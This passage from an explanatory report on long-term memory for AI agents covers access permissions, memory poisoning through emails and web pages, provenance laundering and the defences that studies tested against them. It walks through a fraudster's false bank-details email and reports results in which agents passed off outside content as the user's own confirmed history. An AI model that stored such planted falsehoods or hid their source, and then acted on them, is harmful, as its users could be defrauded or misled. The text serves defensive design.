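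The same rule would also keep Maya's preference for mornings, which she told only to the agent, out of an email arranging a call unless she first widened its audience. That extra step is reasonable for her diagnosis but annoying for a harmless preference, so a designer could give scheduling preferences a wider audience by default.

Dividing memories by purpose can also make them harder to understand. Hannoon and colleagues describe a CIMemories profile that names its user, Troy, and later refers to him only as "he". If the software put the later entry in a separate tier, the model might fail to link "he" to Troy. Using names instead of pronouns when saving an entry would prevent this.

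### Boundaries between agents

Suppose the provider replaces Maya's agent with three, one each for mail, calendar and invoices. If only the invoice agent can read clients' rates, an attacker who takes control of the calendar agent cannot retrieve them directly. But if Maya tells the mail agent that she is moving to Porto, and the calendar agent cannot read what the mail agent stored, it will keep planning meetings around her old address.

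Anthropic lets Claude's chat and Cowork, its feature for longer tasks, share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. Cowork can then draft an update for a user's manager using details from earlier chats. Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer do not use memory.

Agents with separate stores can still pass information to one another. *AgentLeak* (2026) found leaks in 68.8% of its tests of messages between agents, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. Checking only the outputs missed 41.7% of privacy violations. Maya's calendar agent could ask the invoice agent why a client matters and receive the client's confidential rate. When one agent answers another, the software should apply the permissions of the agent that asked and check the message before delivering it.

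Permissions also change over time. The Collaborative Memory system (Rezazadeh et al., 2025) keeps both private and shared memories and represents permissions as a graph whose links show which users may use which agents. It also gives each memory fragment an unchangeable record of its provenance (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *MemLeak*).

Suppose Maya links her bookkeeper to the invoice agent in January and removes the link in June. The software should check the graph at each retrieval, so the bookkeeper loses access in June even to entries from January. Removing the link cannot erase what the bookkeeper has already read or copied. If a shared summary of Maya's income draws on a private rate, a fixed provenance link lets the software trace the summary to that rate and withhold it.

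### Project memory in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude gives each project its own memory, and a search of past chats from inside a project covers only that project. ChatGPT offers a similar option called project-only memory. OpenAI says chats in such a project can refer to one another but not to chats outside it, and outside chats cannot refer to them.

Maya could create a project for each client, so that a rate she discussed in one would not come up in another. She would have to repeat her preference for mornings in each project and open the right project every time. If she mentions the rate in an ordinary chat, Claude may save it in her general memory.

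Projects suit conversations better than incoming mail, which arrives in one inbox for all clients. An agent that handles mail would need to identify the client and then open the matching project. If it could not identify the client, it should work without any client's memory until Maya decided.

### Memory stores and their default

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which give developers more precise control. A store is a collection of text documents. Developers can attach up to eight stores when they start a session, making each one read-only or read-write, and each appears to the agent as a folder. The file system rejects any attempt to change a read-only store, even if a malicious email causes the model to try.

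For a session about one client, Maya's provider could attach a read-only store with her preferences and a read-write store for that client. The model could not reveal another client's rate from memory because that client's store would not be attached. Eight stores per session would be enough even if Maya had twenty clients, since most tasks concern only one client. The provider cannot add or remove stores during a session, so it would have to start a new session if the conversation turned to another client.

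Permissions apply to a whole store. If the confidential rate and the expenses procedure are in the same store, every session that needs the procedure can also read the rate, so Anthropic suggests using several stores when parts of the memory have different owners or access rules.

A store is read-write unless the developer chooses otherwise. This default is practical because an agent that could not write would remember nothing new, and a developer trying the feature might think it was broken. Stores also keep earlier versions for a time, so many bad changes can be undone.

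A developer who wrongly makes a store read-only will find out when the first attempt to save something fails, and can then correct the setting. If they wrongly leave it read-write, everything appears to work, but a session that reads a fraudster's email could rewrite the expenses procedure, and every later session with that store would follow the new version. Anthropic recommends limiting write access for sessions that only read reference material, but the reason it gives is that this makes a store's growth easier to track.

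Read-write is a sensible default for a store that serves one user and one task. For a store that several sessions or people share, requiring the developer to choose would be safer. A developer can also attach the approved procedures as read-only and add a separate read-write store for suggestions. The agent can then record a better way to file train tickets, but the change takes effect only after Maya copies it into the approved store. Anthropic's consolidation feature similarly writes its results to a new store and leaves the original unchanged.

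### When an employer controls the memory

Suppose Maya starts working two days a week for a translation agency and uses its Claude account. The agency is now a principal with some control over her memory in that account. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an owner of the account turns it on, and members then manage their own settings. Claude saves sensitive topics only if the owner separately permits it and the member also agrees, so the agency can't make Claude save them without Maya's consent.

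Owners cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, but administrators can export conversation history, and standard exports include memory entries. If Maya mentions another client's confidential rate while working for the agency, the agency could find it in an export. The restriction prevents casual browsing but does not make the memory private from the employer. An employer may have good reasons for access, such as investigating a leak of customer data, but a fairer design would require an administrator to record the reason for an export and would normally notify the member.

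When an owner turns memory off for the organisation, Claude immediately and permanently deletes every member's entries. An individual user can pause memory and keep its contents. An owner who wanted only a temporary stop could therefore destroy procedures that employees had spent months correcting. A safer design would let owners pause memory for the organisation too, and make deletion a separate step that gives members time to save what they need.

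In OpenAI workspaces, owners and administrators can manage memory settings and set permissions by role. An employer could, for example, allow memory for translators and disable it for staff who handle medical records.

### Permissions for Maya's rate and procedure

Read access to the client's rate needs strict limits because disclosing the rate would break a promise. More people can read the expenses procedure once placeholders have replaced the client details, but a bad change to it would affect every later claim.

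| Principal or task | Client's confidential rate | Expenses procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Read and write | Read and write |
| Her agent, when invoicing that client | Read | No access |
| Her agent, when writing to that client | Read only if Maya asks it to discuss the rate | No access |
| Her agent, when filing expenses | No access | Read, and suggest changes for Maya to approve |
| Her agent, in any other task | No access | No access |
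| Her bookkeeper, while employed | Read | Read, and suggest changes |
| The translation agency | No access | Read only if Maya shares it |
| Clients and their agents | No access | No access |

The client already knows the rate and will find it on each invoice, so it doesn't need to read Maya's memory. Her agent cannot change the rate. If the client proposes a new one, the agent can show Maya the message, and she can update the entry if she accepts.

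## Limiting what untrusted content can do once it is stored

Permissions stop outsiders from writing to Maya's memory directly, but anyone can send her an email, and her agent saves things it reads. If the agent kept nothing between sessions, a false statement in an email could affect only one session. Once stored, the statement can return in every later session with a similar request, and a decay rule that favors frequently used memories may then preserve it. A read-only store protects what is already in it, but the agent still has to save new information somewhere.

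An attacker can plant content in an agent's memory without breaking into it. Sending mail, publishing a page that the agent will read, or controlling part of a tool's output can be enough. Designers can limit the damage when the software saves an entry, when it retrieves one, and when the agent is about to act on one.

### What a few false statements did to a memory

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the damage in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. The experiment used 120 LongMemEval questions, each with a history of about 250 exchanges. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges stating a wrong answer. These 360 false entries made up about 1.2% of the store.

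The simulated attacker knew what the questions would be and could add entries through an untrusted channel, but could not read, change or delete existing memories, or raise the trust level of the new ones. The added entries contained false information but no hidden instructions.

Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The software retrieved 15 entries for each question. On average, three were false, and a false entry always ranked first. Karunanidhi did not try to refine the false entries, so a determined attacker could do more harm. But knowing the questions in advance is a considerable advantage. A fraudster can safely guess that Maya's agent will look up how to pay a supplier, but most of her other requests are harder to predict.

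Aegis screens the content of every entry before saving it. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules that detect hostile instructions, and sends some entries to a language model for a further check. It rejected none of the 360 false entries.

The same screening did well on the attacks it was designed for, catching 83.2% of hostile instructions hidden in tool output in a separate test. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing words that tend to trigger filters, while two other detectors flagged 42.8%. But about three quarters of its catches did not depend on recognising an instruction, because the check for secrets had already flagged strings in those texts that looked like credentials.

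A false account number has the same form as a true one, so software can reject it only by checking it against something outside the text, such as the supplier's own records. Karunanidhi argues that this limits every filter that examines content alone. The argument is convincing for plain false statements, so designers should keep such filters to catch hidden instructions but not rely on them to keep out falsehoods.

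### Why ranking by source failed at both settings

Aegis also takes an entry's source into account when it retrieves memories. It gives each memory m a score for a query q:

score(m) = w_s·sim(q, m) + w_t·τ(m) + w_e·e(m) + w_d·d(m) + w_p·p(m)

Here sim is the similarity between the memory and the query, and τ is the trust level, from 0 to 1, of the channel the memory came through. The other terms cover how useful the memory has been (e), its age (d) and other information about its provenance (p). The designer chooses each weight w. In this experiment, the false entries had a τ of 0 because they came through an untrusted channel, and the user's own conversations had a τ of 0.7.

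Because the terms are added together, high similarity can make up for low trust. If two memories differ only in similarity and trust, the user's own memory ranks above an untrusted one only while

lead in similarity of the untrusted memory < 0.7 × w_t / w_s

| | Shipped setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on similarity, w_s | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Weight on trust, w_t | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Largest lead that trust can outweigh | 0.175 | 0.544 |
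| Accuracy under attack (30.0% with no weight on trust) | 31.7% | 47.5% |

The false entries scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence. The shipped setting was too weak to outweigh that gap, so it had no measurable effect.

Suppose a fraudster's email has a similarity of 0.90 to a question about paying Maya's supplier, and her own note has a similarity of 0.60. If the other terms are equal, the shipped setting scores the email 0.540 and the note 0.465, so the email ranks first. The stronger setting scores the email 0.405 and the note 0.515, which puts the note first.

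In the main experiment, only the false entries had the untrusted label, so the label might have worked like an answer key. Karunanidhi therefore built two further stores and compared the stronger setting with no weight on trust:

| Contents of the store | Accuracy without the trust weight | Accuracy with the stronger weight |
|---|---|---|
| False entries, plus many harmless untrusted entries that no answer required | 31.7% | 70.0% |
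| No false entries, but the evidence for each answer came from an untrusted channel | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the first store, about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless, and the defence still worked. However, the 70.0% makes the defence look better than it is, because the weight also removed harmless entries that might have distracted the model.

In the second store, the software did not retrieve the evidence for any question, though the agent declined to answer in 96.2% of cases instead of inventing something. At the stronger setting, an untrusted memory loses 0.245 points compared with one from the user, while similarity can add at most 0.45. An untrusted memory with a perfect similarity of 1 therefore scores below a trusted memory with a similarity of 0.46.

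This would be a serious problem for Maya, because most of what her clients tell her arrives by email. If the software labelled all incoming mail as untrusted, the stronger setting could hide a client's new deadline as well as a fraudster's account number.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula is both strong enough to resist an attacker and weak enough to keep useful outside information. The experiments covered only two settings of the weight and one search model, so a setting between the two might lose less of that information. But an attacker could then make false entries more similar to the expected question, forcing the designer to raise the weight again.

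Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how many of the retrieved entries can be untrusted. With a limit of two out of 15, for example, false entries could not crowd out Maya's own notes, but a client's email could still appear. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this.

The limit on untrusted entries would have to be below three, because the false entries filled only three of the 15 places. Even then, the model could read a false entry, and that entry could take the place of a genuine email. A limit on places therefore needs a second rule about what the agent may do with an untrusted entry after reading it.

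### How an entry loses its label

Any such rule depends on a record of where each entry came from, and consolidation can remove that record. Suppose Maya's agent reads a web page about filing expenses and saves a summary as "Maya's procedure for train tickets". In a later session, the summary looks like something Maya taught the agent.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models misrepresent the source of outside content when they store it as memories. They gave models outside material and asked them to write useful memories, without telling them to keep track of the source. On tasks derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, messaging, travel and office work, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. The models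 were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

Counting successful attacks can miss memories that have lost their source. With one model, only 8.3% of attacks led to a harmful action, although 99.0% of the memories had lost their source. The memories that hadn't led to a harmful action were still in the store and might have caused harm in a later task.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes two other ways to lose a label. A trusted tool can repeat something it received from an untrusted source. For example, if Maya's accounting software imports an account number from an emailed invoice, the agent may treat the number as coming from the software. Several untrusted entries that agree can also look like independent confirmation, even if one person wrote them all.

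Agents without long-term memory have a similar problem. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that long sessions lose provenance when software summarises earlier text to free space in the context window.

The source label needs to be in a field that the model cannot write to, and other software has to enforce it. Asking the model to mention the source in its notes is not enough. When Xu and colleagues tested memories that contained readable source information, with no check on the agent's actions, between 96.7% and 100% of attacks in their invented test cases still succeeded.

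### Keeping trust tied to the source

One approach is to judge writers by their past behavior. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which each agent has a trust score that rises when it writes consistent entries and falls when it contradicts established ones. An agent whose score drops below 0.3 can no longer write. In one test, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then added contradictory entries for another 100. Its score ended at 0.249, just below the threshold, so it had probably written most of the bad entries before its score was low enough to block it. This method also reveals little about a stranger's first email, and a fraudster who had just taken over a supplier's mailbox would inherit the supplier's good score.

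Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, combines a score for the source with one for the content:

r = min(provenance, content)

The content score can lower a statement's reliability r but never raise it above the level set for its source. Content alone is a poor guide to reliability, because whoever writes a text controls everything the score depends on. In Singh's test, false statements had an average content score of 0.96.

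Singh's system keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new statement. When there are two possible values, a statement in favor of one multiplies its odds by r / (1 − r), where r is the reliability of the source. If email has a reliability of 0.2, each email giving a new account number multiplies the odds of that number by 0.25, so sending more emails lowers its probability. In a simulation, 50 false statements from such a source never overturned a fact that four trusted statements supported. When the system kept only the latest value, the false statements always overturned the fact.

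The same arithmetic can also make an agent reject true information. If the supplier has changed banks, each genuine reminder makes the new account look less likely. Singh found that when correct updates came through a source with a reliability of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. The defence also failed completely when false content passed through a trusted tool and received the tool's higher score. Preventing that requires tracking where the tool got its information, which Singh did not implement.

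Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, propose a way to do this tracking. Whoever writes an entry, whether a user, an agent or a tool, adds a digital signature that proves who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since. The software also links each derived memory to the entries that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. It estimates how strongly each of these "parents" influenced the new memory, and then assigns a trust level:

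trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > θ

Here c is the new memory, w(p, c) is the estimated influence of parent p on c, and θ is a threshold. Higher numbers mean less trust, from 0 for something the user wrote to 3 for outside content. A summary of a stranger's email therefore gets a 3, and so does a summary of that summary, as long as the estimated influence at each step is above θ.

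Signatures alone stopped only one of three simulated types of attack, because an agent validly signs its own summary of a false email. Adding the links stopped all three. In a small test with a real model, the agent took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

MemLineage can also check each part of an action separately. When an agent sends money, for example, the recipient may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside note, though the note can stay in the context window. Ouyang and Hou compared this with a simpler rule that blocks a sensitive action whenever the context contains anything untrusted. The simpler rule allowed none of the 13 legitimate actions that users wanted. Checking each part allowed nine and still blocked every value that came from the attacker.

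The weak point is the estimate of influence. If it is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30% with each new one, it is about 0.22 by the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the software finds no influential parent for that summary and treats it as trusted by default. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on a memory with no known parent, but it would also block a payment instruction that Maya had saved herself, unless she confirmed it again.

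### Authority that a summary cannot raise

Louck's design does not estimate influence. The software records the origin of each entry when it saves it, and the origin determines what the entry may do:

| Origin | What the entry may do |
|---|---|
| The user or an authenticated, trusted tool | Support an action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform the agent |
| Anything else, such as a web page or email | Appear in an answer with its source, but not support an action |

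A derived memory has no more authority than the least trusted material that went into it, however the agent words it. When an untrusted entry suggests a value for an important action, such as the recipient of a payment, the agent may use that value only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the specific action. Each approval is valid once, for one tool, value and amount.

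Louck compared this rule with other types of defence, using eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded after disguising the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following links between memories | 0% | 47% |
| Authority tied to the origin | 0% | 0% |

All four allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources confirmed. The third row shows results for Louck's own version of a rule like MemLineage's, not for MemLineage itself.

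Louck also used a program to check the design's logic on a small model with three memory entries, at most two sessions and a requirement for two confirming sources. The program examined all 3,270 states the model could reach and found none in which an untrusted entry caused an important action without confirmation or approval. A further machine check, combined with an argument by hand, extends the result to larger memories, but Louck has not produced a full machine-checked proof covering memories of every size.

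The result depends on several assumptions:

- The software identifies the channel that each entry came through and labels it correctly.
- The attacker cannot change the labels or break the cryptography.
- The attacker does not control the channel through which the user gives approval.
- The two confirming sources are independent of each other.

Louck tested the last of these. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources.

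The software must also identify which memory supplied each value in an action. This is simple when a payment request contains an account number copied from one entry, but much harder when the model works out a value from several entries. Louck leaves that harder case to later research. The 0% figures therefore show how well the rule works when the labels are right, and are weaker evidence of how often a real product would label values correctly.

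### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

Nearly everything Maya's agent reads is harmless, so even small side effects of a safeguard add up across messages. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured these effects on five long LoCoMo conversations that contained no attacks. Bhowmik ran each 255-question test three times.

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it withheld | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
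|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns that detect hostile phrases | 0% | Nothing | +0.7 |
| Check on the source of each message | 0% | Nothing | +0.8 |
| Model that looks for suspicious messages before saving | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages | +4.7 |
| Model that judges each memory after retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories | +0.6 |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories | +4.7 |

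None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The 4.7-point gains are probably not a real benefit. Blocking one message changes the memories that the software extracts afterwards, and even the source check, which blocked nothing, shifted the result for one conversation by 9 points.

Accuracy scores also miss some of the harm. The model that judged retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of these decisions and found that the memory's content justified only two. In 26 cases, the withheld memory was relevant to the question, but the answer changed from right to wrong in only three of those 26. If Maya's agent lost a relevant memory this way, she might not notice until it caused a problem.

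An earlier version of the study reported that this defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions. Designers who test a defence should therefore use the same model with and without it.

The source check appears to have no downside only because LoCoMo does not record where messages come from, so the check treated every message as the user's own. Singh's drop to 54% and Karunanidhi's drop to 4.2% are better evidence of how much a source rule can reduce performance when useful information comes from outside.

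Bhowmik did not test rules that apply just before an action. These rules need very little computing time; Louck's check takes about a millionth of a second and does not call a model. Their main drawback is that users must spend time and attention approving actions.

### Quarantine, approval and limited authority

Some false entries will get through, but a designer can limit their effects in three ways. A quarantine tier holds entries that the agent cannot retrieve until someone releases them. The system can require a person's approval before an entry moves to a trusted tier. It can also let untrusted entries "inform but not authorise", which means the agent can read and mention them but cannot rely on them for an important action.

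| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Any influence on later sessions | Useful information is unavailable until someone reviews it | Entries pile up, or someone releases a false one |
| Approval before promotion | A false entry gaining trusted status | A decision for each entry | The user approves without checking |
| Inform but not authorise | Important actions based on untrusted entries | A confirmation for some actions | False entries can still distort answers |

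Quarantine is the safest option and the least convenient. Ouyang and Hou simulated a similar defence that withheld stored memories altogether. It stopped all three types of attack but also made all four harmless tasks fail, including answering a question from an outside document. A quarantine that held only suspicious entries would be less disruptive, but the software would have to identify them, and Aegis flagged none of the 360 false entries.

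Xu and colleagues built a version of "inform but not authorise" that sorts actions by risk. An entry from an outside source is enough for the agent to look something up. Opening a page or moving to another part of a site requires support from the user's own history. Sending a message, making a purchase or changing a password requires something the user has confirmed. In their tests, the system stopped every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed all the confirmed ones, provided the labels were correct and the software found the confirmation.

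Xu and colleagues then damaged the labels. With 20% of the source information missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. With 10% of the confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Because only the forged confirmations let attacks through, the record of confirmations needs the strongest protection. They did not measure how soon users tire of confirming things and start to approve without reading.

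This rule would not have prevented the damage Karunanidhi measured, because the agent in that experiment only answered questions. If a false entry leads Maya's agent to give her the wrong deadline, no check is triggered, since the agent isn't making a payment or changing a password. Limiting the places untrusted entries can fill and showing their source in the answer would help in such cases, though neither guarantees a correct answer.

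"Inform but not authorise" is the best default for an agent like Maya's, because so much of her useful information comes from other people. The agent should get her approval before promoting any of it to a trusted fact. Quarantine is better for procedures from outside, because reading one could change many of the agent's small steps, none of them risky enough to need confirmation.

### The supplier's bank details

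The rules from earlier sections already keep the new account number out of Maya's memory. The software saves only a dated record that an email offered "new bank details". With limited authority added, the next payment would work like this:

1. When the email arrives, the software labels it as outside content. It does so even if the message comes from the supplier's usual address, because a fraudster may have taken over the mailbox.
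2. When the next invoice is due, the software retrieves the record along with its label. The agent tells Maya that an email proposed a change and that it has not acted on it.
3. The payment software accepts only an account on the list of approved payees at Maya's bank. Neither the email nor any summary of it can add one.
4. Maya phones the supplier on a number that she had before the email arrived. If the change is genuine, she updates the payee at her bank and approves the payment.

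Under Louck's rule, two independent sources, such as a company's own supplier register and a confirmation from the bank, could replace the translator's approval. She is self-employed and will rarely have both, so in practice the decision is hers. A second email with the same account number would not count as confirmation, and neither would an invoice from the same mailbox or an entry in her accounting software that came from that invoice.

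That makes her phone call the most important step. If she approves the change because the email looks convincing, every design described here will let the payment through. The approval screen should therefore show the old and new accounts side by side, state that the new one came from an email, and ask how she checked it. The call may delay a legitimate payment by a day or two, but if the email is a fraud, it prevents the loss of the whole amount, which she could not recover by restoring an earlier copy of the memory.

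## Letting users see and correct what is kept

Maya's agent may also store mistakes that no attacker put there, because it may misread something she said. She is usually the best person to recognise such a mistake, but she has to find it first. Current products offer three kinds of view: a list of separate entries, a written summary, and the sources behind a particular answer.

### Lists, summaries and sources

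Anthropic's memory page for Claude lists everything it keeps by topic, and a user can open any topic to read, edit or delete it. An edit applies to every later conversation. ChatGPT's older system, saved memories, is also a list of separate items.

ChatGPT's newer system shows a written summary. Users can type a correction, highlight a wrong passage, or ask for more detail. Google began rolling out a similar page for Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that it sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or remove details directly and view a history of changes, so the page works partly like a list. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge could open it in a browser elsewhere with a free account.

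ChatGPT may also show Sources below an answer, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email, and users may be able to mark a source as not relevant. Claude adds citations that link to the past chats it refers to. Gemini has used a simpler label, "Your saved info", which may sometimes appear by mistake, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

| View | What Maya can find out | Main weakness |
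|---|---|---|
| List of entries | What exactly the software has stored | She may never read a long list |
| Written summary | The agent's general picture of her | It can leave out the detail that matters |
| Sources beside an answer | Which entries contributed to that answer | She sees an entry only after it has affected something |

### What can affect an answer without appearing

Neither of ChatGPT's newer displays, the summary and Sources, is complete. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources it does not display individually. The Sources display may not show every factor behind an answer. ChatGPT can also use remembered details to word a web search. If it searched for a printer near Maya's old address, the answer could look normal even though every shop was in the wrong city.

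The controls leave a similar gap. When a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less often, but the source chat, file or email remains. If Maya selected this option for her migraines, the exchange with her doctor's office would still be in her connected mail. The option is useful for true but painful subjects, but it is a poor way to correct false information.

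Claude's list has a smaller gap. If Maya removes a detail from a topic, Claude may still find it by searching her old conversations and use it in an answer. The citation at least shows her where the detail came from.

A designer can close most of the gap by letting users open the exact text the software gave the model for an answer. Users would see every stored item that could have influenced the answer, though not how much each one did. Some users want this kind of display. In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants discussed a visible record of what an assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from, and one said that seeing which data the assistant would save might make them more willing to use it.

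### Summaries that stay current and lists that stay exact

The main argument for automatic summaries is that people don't maintain memory lists. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that saved memories relied on strong cues, such as "remember", and often went out of date. They could also conflict. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's example of a list containing both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The newer system updates its notes over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without any work by the user.

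According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's own tests found that recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. But the 2025 system already combined saved memories with an early version of dreaming, so the tests do not compare a summary with a list. The 2026 system also still makes many mistakes for users to correct.

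The argument for explicit lists is that a user can check them line by line. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune objects that a generated summary cannot preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities as reliably as a list can. Others in the thread had used saved memories for writing rules and work procedures. One warned that detailed notes about medication and follow-up dates could shrink to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication". These individual complaints don't show how many users have the problem, but the loss of detail they describe fits the experiments on consolidation.

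An OpenAI staff member replied that the summary is not meant to replace saved memories, and users can switch back to the list where the option is available. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because the information ChatGPT draws from past chats can change.

People stop reading long lists of what an agent keeps. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers who use coding agents. Many kept a file of standing instructions for the agent. As these files grew, the developers rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent had followed, a problem that 11 of the 12 described.

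The two formats work best together. Maya's expenses procedure and anything else she stated deliberately should be in a list that the background process cannot rewrite. A summary can cover less exact information, such as her current projects, with each sentence linked to the entries it is based on. She can then read one page regularly and open those entries only when something looks wrong.

### What people believe assistants remember

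These views help only people who know there is something to look at. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed memory lasts only as long as one chat. Others thought OpenAI adds their conversations to the model's training data, or that the model writes its own summary of what matters. Several said they did not know how it works. Someone who believes closing a chat clears the memory has no reason to open the memory page. The sample is small and young, so it is better evidence of the range of beliefs than of how common each one is.

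In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had wanted an assistant to forget something. Participants often didn't know whether the information had been saved to memory or was only in the conversation, and some remained unsure after trying to delete it. The study recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so it cannot show how often this happens among users in general.

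This uncertainty is understandable, because users rarely ask for the entries that assistants save. Dash and colleagues' analysis, which mostly covered people in the United States and Europe, found an explicit request behind only 4% of ChatGPT memories. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same share among 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched the message before each of these users' 7,051 ChatGPT memories for a request to remember, in four languages and allowing for misspellings, and found none in 95.36% of cases.

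In Zaman and Hoque's own trials, ChatGPT did not always show its "memory updated" notice. Both analyses cover the older saved-memories system. The newer one also works in the background, so there is little reason to expect users to ask for a larger share of what it remembers.

Most of the memories were at least faithful to what people had typed. Dash and colleagues had a model compare each memory with the user's history:

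| How well the user's messages supported the memory | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Not supported | 4% |

One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which the rating model judged weakly supported. Some of the apparently unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the rating model did not have. Even so, a user with 100 memories might have several based on little or nothing they said. Zaman and Hoque add that a memory can make a passing symptom, such as a cough, look like a lasting condition.

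A memory page should therefore show which entries the user stated and which the software inferred. Maya could then check the inferences first. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends this separation and also suggests distinguishing temporary states from recurring preferences.

### How an agent's guesses return as facts

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that users will correct an agent's wrong memories when it says something mistaken in conversation. The researchers simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from US census survey records. A model played each user in 80 sessions with an ordinary support agent. The software kept summaries of the sessions in both conditions of the experiment, but the agent could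 read the earlier summaries in only one. This let the researchers compare how much the summaries revealed in each condition.

Memory can create a loop that makes a user's profile more precise, even though no one is trying to extract anything. For example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the agent records it in its summary. In a later session, the agent gives advice that assumes shift work. The user agrees and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary.

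With memory, 38.1% of the agent's responses stated, assumed or asked about something it could know only from an earlier session. After the agent's first reply, users revealed the exact value of an attribute 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without it. The rates were almost the same in users' opening messages, which suggests that the agent's replies caused the extra disclosure.

To test whether the loop strengthens itself, the researchers removed every mention of some attributes from the agent's responses for ten sessions. Users then revealed the exact value for the first time for 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes the researchers left alone. The reduction was about twice what it would have been if each mention affected only the next message.

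About 3% of responses also carried forward an incorrect value from an earlier session. The simulated users corrected 31% of these and let 68% pass, and 45% went back into the record uncorrected. Real people may correct more or fewer, but it is natural to let an irrelevant mistake pass. In a small trial with eight people, the researchers could infer more new attributes for every participant while memory was on.

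The simplest remedy was to instruct the agent not to state, assume or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. Kaneko and colleagues tested this with two models and compared it with removing revealing details from each summary before saving it. Another model rated each response's helpfulness and its coherence (how well it fits with and builds on what the user said earlier).

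| Condition | Attributes inferred correctly | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with the instruction | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, with revealing details removed | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The instruction lowered coherence by 0.3 points and did not reduce helpfulness. When a different model played the users, helpfulness also fell slightly. These losses are a small drawback given that the instruction brought the leak back to the level without memory, although the leak itself was only five percentage points after 80 sessions.

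If the instruction leads the agent to stop voicing its assumptions, Maya loses one of her chances to notice a wrong one, and the scores don't measure that loss. The memory page and the source display then matter more, because they let her check assumptions without discussing them with the agent.

A user should also be able to mark an entry as wrong without supplying the right answer. In the simulations, correcting a value disclosed the attribute, and declining to discuss it tended to shift the model's next guess towards a sensitive value, such as having no health insurance. A "this is wrong" button would avoid both problems, provided the software does not treat its use as a clue.

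### What the law says about wrong entries

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, any data that is inaccurate given the purpose for which it is used. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement.

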